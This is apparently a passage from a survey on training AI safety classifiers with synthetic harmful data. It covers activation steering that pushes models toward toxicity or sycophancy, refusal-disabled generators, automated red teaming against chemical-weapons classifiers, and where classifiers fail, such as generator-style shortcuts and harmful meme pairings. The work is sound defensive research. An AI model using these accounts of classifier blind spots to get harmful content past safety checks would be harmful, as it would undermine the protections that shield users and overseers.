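A builder can also make a model produce harmful text without asking for any. Deshpande and colleagues took 128 pairs of examples, one violating a norm and one complying with it, and recorded the activations that each produced inside a language model. From these they derived a vector v that points towards the violation. In the simplest version, v is the average difference between the two sets of activations. They then gave the model an ordinary request and, at every step of its answer, changed its activations h to

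h + λv,

where a larger λ means stronger steering. They did this for four concepts: toxicity, hallucination (inaccurate or invented statements), sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth) and unfaithfulness (claims that a supplied document does not support). They used two sizes of the model OLMo-2, four ways of deriving the vector and ten strengths.

Stronger steering usually made the answers more alike. Deshpande and colleagues measured variety across a set of answers by how much the set could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. This variety fell with stronger steering in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as strong as −0.93. Each correlation for an individual steering method is based on only ten steering strengths. Vocabulary variety within single answers fell much less, so a builder who read the answers one at a time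 could miss the repetition.

To test whether steered text is useful, they replaced the violating examples in each dataset's training data with answers steered with the smaller OLMo model and kept the compliant examples. They then fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B as a classifier on this data. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on the original violations and on violations obtained by prompting. The table gives each classifier's AUROC on the original test set.

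| Concept | Original violations | Prompted | Best steered run | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

In these runs, they steered every layer of the model. They also tried steering one layer at a time, for unfaithfulness only, and report that 12 of 24 runs beat prompting, though only 11 do in the scores they list. By their count, 41 of 136 steered configurations beat prompting. The best run for each concept is the one with the highest test score, which biases the comparison in steering's favor. Choosing the sycophancy run by validation score instead gives a test AUROC of 0.771, still higher than prompting's.

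The original violations gave the best classifier for every concept, by a wide margin for three of the four. The gap of 0.16 on sycophancy is many times larger than the loss of around 0.01 after SMOTE in the clinical data. But a lack of variety in the generated examples is only one possible reason for such gaps. On toxicity, steering barely made the answers more toxic, so the training data probably contained many harmless texts labelled toxic. More variety would not have fixed this failure of class fidelity.

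Deshpande and colleagues then tried to predict which steered data would be useful without training a classifier. A language model scored each answer for steering success, meaning how clearly it showed the violation, and another model scored its coherence. They combined scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. The table shows how each signal correlated with test AUROC.

| Concept | Success | Coherence | Success and coherence | Success, coherence and variety of word sequences |
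|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.77 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Sycophancy | −0.41 | −0.69 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Unfaithfulness | −0.57 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | −0.79 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

Steering success alone would have been a bad guide to classifier quality, because the runs with the most blatant violations produced the worst classifiers. Adding variety to the combined score helped moderately, and Deshpande and colleagues recommend that score because it correlated positively with AUROC for all four concepts. Coherence alone was a much better guide for three of the concepts but was misleading for sycophancy. Each correlation is based on 28 runs, which are not independent because they use four methods at seven strengths each. Even if they were independent, a correlation of 0.27 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6.

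The experiment also can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of length. Stronger steering made the smaller model's answers less coherent, less varied and, in most cases, shorter. The prompts for the comparison data limited sycophantic and toxic answers to two sentences, whereas steered answers could run to 256 tokens. A classifier could learn to treat length as a sign of a violation, which would fail on a test set where violations have different lengths.

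Builders who have some real examples would normally add synthetic ones to them rather than replace them. When Deshpande and colleagues did this, even with poor steered data, the classifier was about as good as one trained on the original data alone. Their training sets held hundreds of original violations, so we can't infer from this what would happen with ten.

### One generator or several

Using several language models to write the examples should help if each has its own habits and refuses different requests. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had 12 models answer questions that people had already answered. The human answers were about a third as long and overlapped less in wording. They scored 89 on a scale where 100 means no overlap, and the models' answers scored 80. Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama models on answers from either one model or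 several, and the models trained on several sources were better at predicting human text. But the single source in that comparison was the same Llama model they fine-tuned, so a single source from a different family might also have done better. The experiment also trained models to write answers, not to classify them.

*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on combined text from three language models consistently did better than those trained on text from one. However, the combined datasets were three times as large, which could explain the gain.

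To measure what each of their eight generators contributed, Zhang and colleagues spread reference points over the embeddings of all the generated texts and counted how many points were nearest to each model's texts. Claude 3 Haiku wrote 2.4% of the texts, but its texts were nearest to 5.8% of the points, so they did not just repeat what the other models wrote. But a model's texts can occupy their own region of the embedding space through style alone, without adding a new kind of harm. Models from three companies wrote the metaphors for time, and four-fifths of the metaphors still mentioned a river. Jiang and colleagues therefore warn that a group of models may not provide true diversity if their training overlaps.

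*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compares how the generator and the kinds of harm in the data affect probes. Four language models wrote training conversations, and Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of them to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that followed the user's instruction. Each of these three targets had four to six evaluation sets, which Checkervarty treated as separate kinds of conversation.

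For each evaluation set, Checkervarty estimated how many training examples a probe needed to make half of its eventual improvement. The probe's target and the evaluation set explained 42% to 45% of the variation in this number. The generator, the model whose activations the probe read, and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. When all the training examples were of the right kind, a probe for harmful replies needed only about 7 generated examples to reach that point.

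A probe trained on one kind of harmful reply was less accurate on the others, with an AUROC of 0.86 on generated examples and 0.75 on examples from existing datasets. A few examples of a missing kind may therefore help more than hundreds more of a familiar one, whichever model writes them. But when Checkervarty left one kind of harmful reply out of the training data, the probe still improved on that kind 90% as much as usual with generated data, and 76% as much with data from existing datasets.

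The drop from 0.86 to 0.75 could mean that generated kinds of harm resemble one another more than real kinds do. A builder who tested only on generated text would then overestimate how well a classifier handles unfamiliar harm. The drop could also come from the size of the training sets, since the existing datasets provided only 290 examples for training these probes, compared with about 600 from each generator.

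### Training on generated text, testing on human text

A classifier trained only on generated text can do well on text by people. Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on 67,452 of their generated texts, half of them hateful. The resulting classifier averaged an F1 of 77.5% on four benchmarks it had not been trained on. Three existing classifiers averaged 71% to 75%, and a fourth, trained on 13 existing hate-speech datasets, averaged 78.5%. One of the four benchmarks consists of text by language models about the same 34 identity groups, so the average somewhat overstates how well the classifier transfers to human writing.

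To make their data varied, Zhang and colleagues took hateful posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, and had GPT-4o describe the likely writer of each. They removed near-duplicates, added 200,000 general descriptions of people from another source, and then picked 2,285 descriptions that were as different from one another as possible. Each prompt asked for a monologue by one of these characters. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, the average distance between texts, measured as 1 minus cosine similarity, was 0.58 with the characters and 0.42 without them. The forum posts supplied much of the variety in the training data, although none of the posts were included in it. Someone building a classifier from ten examples of a rare kind of misuse has no comparable source of variety.

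The labels may have narrowed the data again. Six existing models and moderation tools classified each text, and Zhang and colleagues labelled it hateful if at least four classified it as hateful. In a sample of 400, the label matched the majority view of three human annotators 87% of the time. But if most of the models and tools miss a coded form of hate, examples of it are labelled harmless in the training data, and the new classifier learns the same mistake. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes a similar problem with filters that keep synthetic examples only if they agree with a limited set of real ones. Such filters tend to discard valid but rare cases, especially when real data are scarce.

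Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, got worse results from generated text on a related task. They trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely, using pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. People wrote the toxic sentences in one training set. In the others, language models with their refusals disabled generated them from neutral sentences or negative film reviews. On human-written test sentences, the model trained on human data scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Models trained on toxic versions of neutral sentences scored 0.428 to 0.459, and those trained on toxic versions of film reviews scored 0.322 to 0.362.

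Pletenev and colleagues blame the generators' narrow vocabulary of insults. The human data contained 390 different insults, and each generated set had between 293 and 386. One generator used a single expletive more than 15,000 times, while the most common insult in the human data appeared about 6,000 times. The generators could not refuse, so refusals do not explain the repetition.

Their figures only weakly support the idea that this repetition caused the poor results. The trained models' output still contained 34 different insults after training on human data and 36 to 49 after training on generated data. If a lack of variety were responsible, the more varied generated sets should have left fewer insults. But across the ten generated sets, the correlation between variety and the number of insults left is about 0.1, and in the wrong direction. The set with the 15,000 repetitions left 36,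 among the best results. The low scores after training on film reviews came mostly from changes in meaning, which is a problem of fidelity.

### Rewriting real examples

A builder who has real examples can ask a language model to rewrite them instead of writing new ones. If the model rewrites each example ten times, every kind of harm keeps its original share of the data. For example, if 5% of the originals are about stalking, 5% of the rewrites will be too, unless the model refuses to rewrite those or changes their subject. When the model writes new examples, the shares depend on its own probabilities and the prompt, and stalking may hardly appear. But new examples can include kinds of harm that the originals lack, which rewriting, like SMOTE, generally cannot add.

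SMOTE contracts the class by averaging pairs of examples, which rewriting doesn't do. If a rewrite's embedding equals the original's plus some random variation, the rewrites vary at least as much as the originals. They lose variety only if the model also shifts every text towards its own style. If each rewrite moves a fifth of the way towards one common point, the variance due to differences between originals falls to 0.8², or 64%, of its former value, slightly below the two-thirds that remains after SMOTE with distant partners. Random variation between rewrites can bring the total variance back up without restoring the differences between originals.

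Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, found that rewrites of harmful posts gave similar results to the real posts in their experiments. They were testing whether language models would carry out harmless tasks, such as translation, on harmful text. Because most of their material was synthetic, they compared synthetic text with real text by having models without safety training rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan, keeping the meaning as close as possible. Of the rewrites, 184 were still harmful according to OpenAI's moderation tool. They gave these and the matching originals to nine language models, with nine tasks for each post, and counted the tasks that led to a harmful response. One model averaged 4.10 tasks per post with the real posts and 4.01 with the rewrites. The two averages differed by less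 than 0.1 for every model, and Chu and colleagues report no significant differences.

This is evidence against the view that text by language models is always a poor substitute. It fits the argument about rewriting, since each of the 184 rewrites had its own original. The toxic sentences that Pletenev and colleagues used were also rewrites, but of neutral sentences, so the model added insults to topics that came from people.

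However, Chu and colleagues did not train a classifier, and they compared average responses, which can match even when one set is less varied than the other. If the rewriting had turned 10 unusual posts out of the 184 into ordinary ones, and each change had led to one more harmful response, the average would have risen by only 0.05. Chu and colleagues also dropped the 16 rewrites that the moderation tool no longer flagged as harmful. Someone building a classifier who kept them labelled "harmful" would have mislabelled 8% of the data, and someone who dropped them might lose the posts whose harm was hardest to recognise.

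## Images, speech and image-text pairs

A digital picture is already a list of numbers, so a builder can run SMOTE on its pixels without computing an embedding first, but the results are rarely usable. For example, averaging a photograph of a dog on the left of a lawn with one of a dog on the right produces a lawn with two transparent dogs, instead of the one solid dog that a useful new example would show.

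The blend also has less contrast than the originals. If two unrelated pictures have equal contrast, measured as the standard deviation of their pixel values, their average has 71% of that contrast. This is a visible form of contraction, and a classifier trained on such blends could learn that washed-out pictures are harmful. Choosing near neighbours as partners doesn't help much, since two pictures can have similar pixels just because they share a background.

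### Interpolating in a latent space

Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2021), in *DeepSMOTE*, avoided the double exposure by interpolating somewhere other than in the pixels. They used an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Their method has four steps:

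1. Train the autoencoder on pictures of every class, so that it can learn basic shapes from the common classes.
2. Encode the pictures of the rare class.
3. Run SMOTE on the codes.
4. Decode the new codes into pictures.

The decoder was trained only on complete objects, so it is more likely to turn a code halfway between the codes for two dogs into one slightly blurred dog than into two transparent ones.

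The limits of interpolation still apply to the codes. In one experiment, the rarest class had 80 pictures, each with a code of 600 numbers. The synthetic codes for that class therefore spanned at most 79 of the 600 dimensions.

One part of the training may add to the contraction. Dablain and colleagues also encode several pictures of one class, shuffle the codes, decode them, and penalise the squared difference between each decoded picture and the picture whose place it has taken. They intend this to add variety, but the picture with the smallest average squared difference from random members of a class is the average of that class. If this penalty had the same weight as the ordinary reconstruction error, the best output for any picture would lie halfway between that picture and the class average, leaving only a quarter of the variance. This calculation assumes a perfectly flexible decoder,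 so the real effect may be smaller.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the classes, in percent, for three of the paper's five datasets. BAGAN and GAMO are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces by hair type (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
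| SMOTE on pixels | 81.5 | 28.0 | 60.3 |
| BAGAN | 92.6 | 42.4 | 68.6 |
| GAMO | 95.5 | 44.7 | 66.1 |
| DeepSMOTE | 96.2 | 45.3 | 72.4 |

DeepSMOTE clearly beat SMOTE applied to pixels, but its lead over the better GAN was small except on faces. Dablain and colleagues did not include training without oversampling or with duplicated examples in this comparison, so we can't tell how much any of the methods helped.

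These results are now mostly of historical interest. The pictures were at most 32 pixels wide, and the GANs learned only from the classifier's training data. *Data Balancing Strategies*, a 2025 survey, still credits DeepSMOTE with avoiding mode collapse, in which a GAN keeps making similar pictures. But builders can now use large text-to-image generators. These were trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, so like language models they can add kinds of examples that the builders never had.

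Selecting generated images by a quality measure doesn't guarantee a better classifier. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) reports scores for seven kinds of skin lesion. Real data alone averaged 0.571, while generated images selected by 13 quality measures averaged between 0.392 and 0.500. For the rarest kind, a benign growth called dermatofibroma, six of the 13 selections beat real data, and the best scored 0.300, compared with 0.106 for real data. There were only 23 validation images of this growth, so luck could explain much of the difference.

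*The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) found little difference in accuracy between using synthetic images, oversampling and class weights on an imbalanced set of weld defects. In another experiment, which used computer models of objects, rendering a view every 5 degrees instead of every 30 increased the pool of synthetic images from about 4,700 to 9,000 but did not significantly change accuracy. The extra views were presumably too similar to the existing ones.

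### A visual style that gives away the label

A classifier trained on generated pictures can learn to detect generated images instead of harmful ones, even when the pictures are varied. Suppose a builder has 100 real photographs of violence, adds 9,900 generated ones, and uses 10,000 real photographs as harmless examples. A classifier that flagged everything that looked generated would catch 99% of the harmful training images with no false alarms. It would also miss all the violence in real photographs that users upload, and flag every image from an image generator, including the harmless ones.

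Networks can very easily learn to recognise generated pictures. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, had a model describe real photographs of bears and big cats, then gave the descriptions to four current image generators, which produced 32,200 pictures with roughly the same content. Many looked photorealistic to people, but a network distinguished them from the real photographs almost perfectly.

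To find out how badly this could go wrong, they trained a classifier on generated pictures with correct labels and real ones with reversed labels. It misclassified as few as 0.5% of generated pictures, but 99.25% of real ones. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier, but if it did, a test on generated pictures alone could not reveal the problem.

Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 ordinary networks on generated pictures only. The networks that made fewer errors on generated pictures tended to make fewer on real ones too, with an r² of up to 0.92. A builder could therefore use generated pictures to choose between networks. But a high correlation doesn't mean the two error rates are equal, and they recommend rigorous validation on real data.

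Balancing the number of examples may not remove the shortcut. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) describes a dataset in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. Adding generated pictures of land birds on water balances the counts, but most generated pictures with water then show land birds, while most real ones show water birds. The paper proves that adding synthetic pictures to datasets biased in this way always leaves some link between the label and the combination of background and source (real or generated).

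One method trains first on a balanced set of generated pictures and then on real ones alone. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 20% compared with earlier methods. For a safety classifier, the same generator could make both the harmful and harmless pictures for the first stage, so that its style no longer reveals the label, but the second stage needs real harmful pictures.

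### Tests on real pictures

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image classifiers on about 10,000 labelled pictures, some real and some generated. One classifier, MultiHeaded, was trained to recognise unsafe content using only generated pictures. The table compares its F1 scores with those of GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model whose scores give an idea of how difficult each set was.

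| Category | MultiHeaded, generated | MultiHeaded, real | GPT-4V, generated | GPT-4V, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.815 | 0.692 | 0.827 | 0.866 |
| Violence | 0.533 | 0.247 | 0.712 | 0.774 |
| Shocking | 0.780 | 0.644 | 0.875 | 0.724 |
| Political | 0.744 | 0.209 | 0.909 | 0.605 |
| Hate | 0.225 | 0.320 | 0.254 | 0.556 |

MultiHeaded did worse on real sexual and violent pictures than on generated ones, while GPT-4V did slightly better. This suggests that MultiHeaded had learned features specific to generated pictures. MultiHeaded's score dropped most on political pictures, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-4V's score also fell sharply there. F1 also depends on how common unsafe pictures are in each set.

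The problem also occurs in the other direction. Two classifiers trained on real photographs, NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, did worse on generated sexual pictures than on real ones. Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the generated pictures that classifiers misclassified had an artistic style or consisted of several small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features mattered, they made 153 versions of 17 real unsafe pictures, some in the style of an oil painting and some as grids. As the style became stronger or the grid finer, three classifiers trained on real pictures generally recognised fewer of them.

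Developers can deliberately vary the style of synthetic images. For Google's image safety classifier, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes prompts that combine a harmful topic with a setting and a style, such as pixel art or pointillism. On sexual content, the classifier's F1 was 88.6% on a benchmark of generated pictures and 64.2% on relabelled pictures from UnsafeBench, which include real ones. The drop is probably due to a harder benchmark rather than synthetic training data, because GPT-4o mini, which was not trained on Google's synthetic pictures, fell by almost as much, from 80.3% to 57.1%.

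Real pictures also need reliable labels, and existing classifiers often disagree about which ones are harmful. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports results for four safety classifiers on 1.5 million photographs from the web. Each classifier flagged between 0.94% and 3.38% of the photographs, and at least one classifier flagged 6.1%. Since the four rates add up to only about 6.6%, at least 92% of the flagged photographs were flagged by just one classifier. The paper points out that the four agreed more closely on real pictures than on synthetic ones, but on the real pictures they mostly agreed about which ones were safe.

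### Synthetic voices

Text-to-speech software can turn labelled hateful posts into labelled recordings. An, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection*, made 14,183 training clips this way. They tested their classifiers on 300 sentences, using a synthetic version of each and a recording by one of ten volunteers.

A classifier that worked directly on the audio correctly labelled 71.0% of the synthetic clips and 71.4% of the human ones. It was less successful at finding the hateful moments within a clip. Its recall for these moments fell from 43.7% on synthetic speech to 28.0% on human speech, while precision rose from 43.0% to 56.9%. The classifier marked fewer moments in human speech, so a lower threshold might restore some recall, but F1 also fell, from 43.3% to 37.6%.

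This is encouraging for whole clips, but the test was easy in that the volunteers read from a script in quiet rooms, whereas real abuse may come with shouting, music or several people talking at once. The labels also came from the written posts, so the training data could not include speech that is hateful only because of its tone. For example, "How nice to see you people here" can be a welcome or a sneer, so a builder who labels it harmful has the wrong label if the software reads it in a friendly voice.

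### When the picture and the caption are both harmless

The comparison with SMOTE breaks down most clearly for memes. For example, a photograph of gulls fighting over chips with the caption "Visitors from the next village arriving for lunch" would insult the villagers, although the picture and the caption are each harmless alone. So would a photograph of an empty bookshelf with the caption "Great inventions from the next village". Swapping the two captions would make both memes puzzling but inoffensive.

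Generating pictures and captions separately would often lose the insult, because it depends on how they are paired. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of insult, and each needs its own kind of picture and its own kind of caption. Random pairing would produce a match only one time in ten, so 90% of the memes labelled harmful would be harmless, even though every picture and caption could look realistic and the set could be as varied as the original. Interpolating the picture and caption together doesn't solve the problem, because a point between two different insults may be neither.

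Some classifiers could not learn the distinction even from perfect data. Suppose a classifier scores the picture and the caption separately and flags the meme if the sum is above a threshold. To classify all four memes correctly, it must score both insults above the threshold and both swapped memes below it. But the two insults contain the same pictures and captions as the two swapped memes, so each pair has the same total score, and the classifier misclassifies at least one meme. A linear probe on concatenated picture and caption embeddings has the same limitation.

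Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built a dataset of 10,000 memes to test for this. Where possible, their annotators found a new picture or a new caption that made a hateful meme harmless, and added the result to the data. These were the AUROC scores on the test set:

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Picture only (better of two) | 0.58 |
| Caption only | 0.69 |
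| Average of separate picture and caption scores | 0.69 |
| Picture and caption together (best model) | 0.75 |

Averaging the picture and caption scores was hardly better than using the caption alone, as expected from the argument about sums. The best model combined the picture and the caption inside the network, but it labelled only 69% of the memes correctly, compared with 85% for people. Google says that ShieldGemma 2's scope excludes harm that arises from the combination of a picture and the text on it.

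### Examples that builders should not or cannot make

Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025), in *Labels or Input?*, generated harmless examples instead of harmful ones to avoid adding to the hateful material in the world. From the same challenge, they took memes in which only the caption was hateful, had a language model write a neutral caption, and had an image generator produce a similar picture with the new text. They also criticise MixGen, which mixes pictures and captions at random, because the combinations often make no sense.

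Adding 2,479 of these harmless memes to the training data improved F1 for nine of ten models. The best model's F1 rose from 69.6% to 71.3%, although each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Some of the gain may come from having 16% more training memes. Because every generated meme was labeled "not hateful", a classifier could learn to treat the generator's style as a sign that a meme is harmless. Hateful memes made with the same generator might then avoid detection. The test set contained only original memes, so it could not show whether this happened.

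The method also needs some harmful examples to interpolate between, but the law prohibits builders from holding sexual images of children. The dataset that Qu and colleagues built contains no such images. Generating them instead is also illegal in some places. In Britain, for example, the ban covers generated images that look like photographs.

Builders can instead compare a digital fingerprint of each picture with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images, which authorised organisations maintain. This finds exact or slightly altered copies but cannot recognise new images. To look for new ones, a builder can combine two classifiers trained on lawful data, one that recognises sexual content and one that estimates age, and flag any picture classified as both sexual and showing a minor. If each classifier caught 90% of the relevant cases and their errors were independent, together they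 would catch 81%. The true figure could be much lower, because an age classifier trained on everyday photographs may work badly on sexual images. The builder cannot lawfully test this alone and would need help from an organisation permitted to hold the material.

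## How deployed safety classifiers use synthetic harmful data

Builders of text classifiers face fewer legal limits on their training data, and several have published how they make it. Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI (a developer of language models) and the Chinese security company Sangfor all train safety classifiers partly or mainly on text written by language models. All four do more than ask a model for harmful examples and train on the output.

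### Anthropic's recipe

Anthropic starts from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. The one published in *Constitutional Classifiers* concerns chemical weapons. Its harmful part lists activities such as acquiring restricted chemicals and evading export controls. Its harmless part covers ordinary chemistry, such as that of baking, and everyday topics outside chemistry. The harmless part also includes harmful topics outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because Anthropic wanted this classifier to flag only chemical weapons.

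A language model without refusal training then turns the rules into examples, and Anthropic filters, transforms and supplements them:

| Step | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|
| Write rules for harmful and harmless categories | Coverage and a sharper boundary |
| Generate queries for all the categories | Coverage |
| Generate both harmful and harmless answers to each query | A sharper boundary |
| Remove refusals | Correct labels |
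| Translate, paraphrase and otherwise transform the texts | Surface variety |
| Have a model attack the system (automated red teaming) | Coverage of ways of asking |
| Add pools of benign queries and answers | A sharper boundary |

The rules do the most to keep kinds of harm from being left out of the data. If a builder lists 20 categories and requests 500 queries for each, every category makes up 5% of the data, even those the model would rarely have chosen on its own. The model may still repeat itself within a category, and any category the builder didn't list will still be missing.

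How much a list of conversation types helps depends on what the classifier has to detect. Checkervarty gave generators only a definition and one worked example, with no such list. Probes that detect harmful replies came within 0.03 of their final AUROC after training on 30 generated examples. Probes that detect whether a reply followed the user's instruction averaged an AUROC of only 0.71 with 590 examples, whereas similar probes trained on the evaluation data reached 0.98.

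Translation, paraphrase and other rewriting cannot add new kinds of harm, but they can vary the wording greatly, especially in combination. Ten transformations give 90 ordered pairs, which would turn 1,000 queries into 90,000 texts containing the same 1,000 requests. Automated red teaming in Anthropic's system has a similar limit because it takes its forbidden questions from the synthetic queries. The model receives descriptions of known attack techniques and writes new, often longer conversations aimed at getting those questions answered.

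Anthropic collected its pool of benign examples from outside contractors instead of using customers' conversations. If the contractors' examples were the only harmless ones, a classifier could learn to treat text in a language model's style as harmful, much as an image classifier can learn to detect generated pictures. The training data also includes harmless text that a model generated from the constitution, which makes this shortcut less useful.

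### Which steps made a difference

Anthropic tested the harmless rules by training classifiers without the texts generated from them, while keeping the benign pool. Including the generated harmless texts improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Anthropic attributes this to the texts showing the classifier more precisely where harm begins, which permits a better threshold. The improvement could also have come from removing the shortcut based on style.

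A second experiment favours Anthropic's explanation. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless topics also lowered performance, most clearly for the classifier that reads answers. The two remaining groups still contained harmless text written by a language model, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain the drop. The classifier apparently needed examples of each kind of harmless topic.

More training data improved the classifiers substantially, and using more transformations generally improved them too. Anthropic tested the effect of transformations using a quarter of the usual amount of training text. If that amount stayed fixed as the number of transformations grew, the improvement from adding them came from more varied text rather than more text.

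These tests varied the form of the requests much more than their content. All the test attacks sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, which Anthropic disguised in many ways. Some of the disguises were absent from the training data, so the classifiers generalised to new forms. The tests didn't measure how well the classifiers would recognise a kind of harm that the constitution omits.

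Adding automated attacks to the training data sometimes made the classifiers worse, because many of the attacks got answers that looked harmful but did not address the forbidden question. Anthropic therefore had a language model compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. It also added about as many benign questions on the same harmful topics, such as how civilians can protect themselves. Together, the attacks and benign questions made up less than 2% of the training data.

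For the chemical-weapons classifier, Anthropic left out the red-teaming data because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the harmful categories and added noise. Examples near the boundary can help a classifier separate the classes only if they are labeled correctly. More varied examples would not have fixed the failures here, because the problem was that examples did not reliably belong to the class they were meant to represent.

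### Thresholds set on real conversations

Developers can train a classifier on synthetic data and still set its threshold using real traffic. They then don't need to correct its scores for the base rate, because they only have to find a score that few ordinary conversations exceed.

For the chemical-weapons system, Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most test attacks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. It allowed larger increases for single questions and for a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, had refused about 44% of traffic.

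The classifiers block some users more often than average. In 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. A builder whose customers are mostly chemists would need a different threshold or more harmless chemistry in the training data.

The successor system generates synthetic data the same way, but its constitution also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of public conversations. With these thresholds, three systems (two single-stage and one two-stage) refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production queries. WildChat was thus a reasonable stand-in for Anthropic's own traffic, though it somewhat overestimated the refusal rate.

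The final version's flag rate of 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. Builders can measure a flag rate without labelling any traffic, and when harm is very rare, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate.

Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% must have causes other than the new design, such as different thresholds, rules or traffic.

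Developers can use real conversations to measure how many alarms a threshold will raise, but these conversations contain too little harm to measure how much the threshold will miss. Anthropic estimates the missed harm from attacks, and human testers have found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in each successive system.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google chose the probes' threshold that gave the lowest weighted error over several validation sets. False alarms on ordinary prompts (including user traffic with personal details removed) had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. In a million exchanges of which 100 are harmful, about 1,000 false alarms would count as much as one missed attack.

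Alfano and colleagues set their 5% threshold using difficult harmless conversations. At that threshold, the classifier flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users. They could have lowered the threshold for ordinary coding work and caught more harm with the same number of interruptions.

### Real traffic in the training data

Anthropic suggests that training data closer to production traffic could yield better classifiers. It also warns that builders who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of test cases. *UniGuard* (2026), which describes a classifier trained partly on generated conversations with AI agents, similarly cautions that such conversations may carry over the generator's biases and may not capture the complexity of deployed systems.

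Alfano and colleagues drew 53% of their 52,387 training conversations from deployment, 33% from automated red teaming and 14% from vendors. They based many of the red-teaming scenarios on two public catalogues of hacking techniques to get broad coverage. The table compares their probe's performance on new conversations from the two largest sources. The strict threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of harmless validation conversations, and the loose threshold allowed them in 5%.

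| Test conversations | Harmful caught, strict | Harmless flagged, strict | Harmful caught, loose | Harmless flagged, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red teaming | 92.1% | 0.21% | 97.8% | 2.48% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.32% | 92.5% | 6.93% |

At the strict threshold, the probe missed 8% of the harmful synthetic conversations and 27% of the harmful conversations from deployment. It also raised more false alarms on the deployment data, so changing the threshold could not have brought both error rates down to their synthetic levels. A builder who tested only on synthetic conversations would have greatly underestimated the probe's errors in deployment.

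Deployment data made up the largest part of the training set, so a shortage of it did not cause the gap. The synthetic conversations may be more alike and therefore easier to learn, or real users' intentions may be harder to make out. The true gap could also be larger or smaller than it appears, because a language model labelled the data and excluded ambiguous passages, where its reasoning led to conflicting answers, from both training and testing.

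Synthetic data can help a builder who already has realistic examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes trained on both synthetic examples and samples standing in for deployment data did better than probes trained on those samples alone. Training on synthetic data first and then fine-tuning on the other samples worked slightly better than mixing the two. The method for images that trains on generated pictures before real ones uses a similar order.

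The amount of data that helps differs greatly between systems. Anthropic trained its probe on about a quarter of its synthetic exchanges because more did not help, but the probe by Alfano and colleagues was still improving at a million labelled passages. One possible reason is that their extra data kept adding new situations, while Anthropic's added more versions of familiar ones. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's probe is linear, while the other has a memory of earlier tokens and can learn more complicated patterns.

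Two classifiers trained on the same synthetic data can make different mistakes. Anthropic's probe reads the activations of the model it protects. Anthropic found that the probe's scores on attacks correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe and a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The activations reflect everything the protected model learned in training, so the probe may recognise some cases that the synthetic examples represent poorly.

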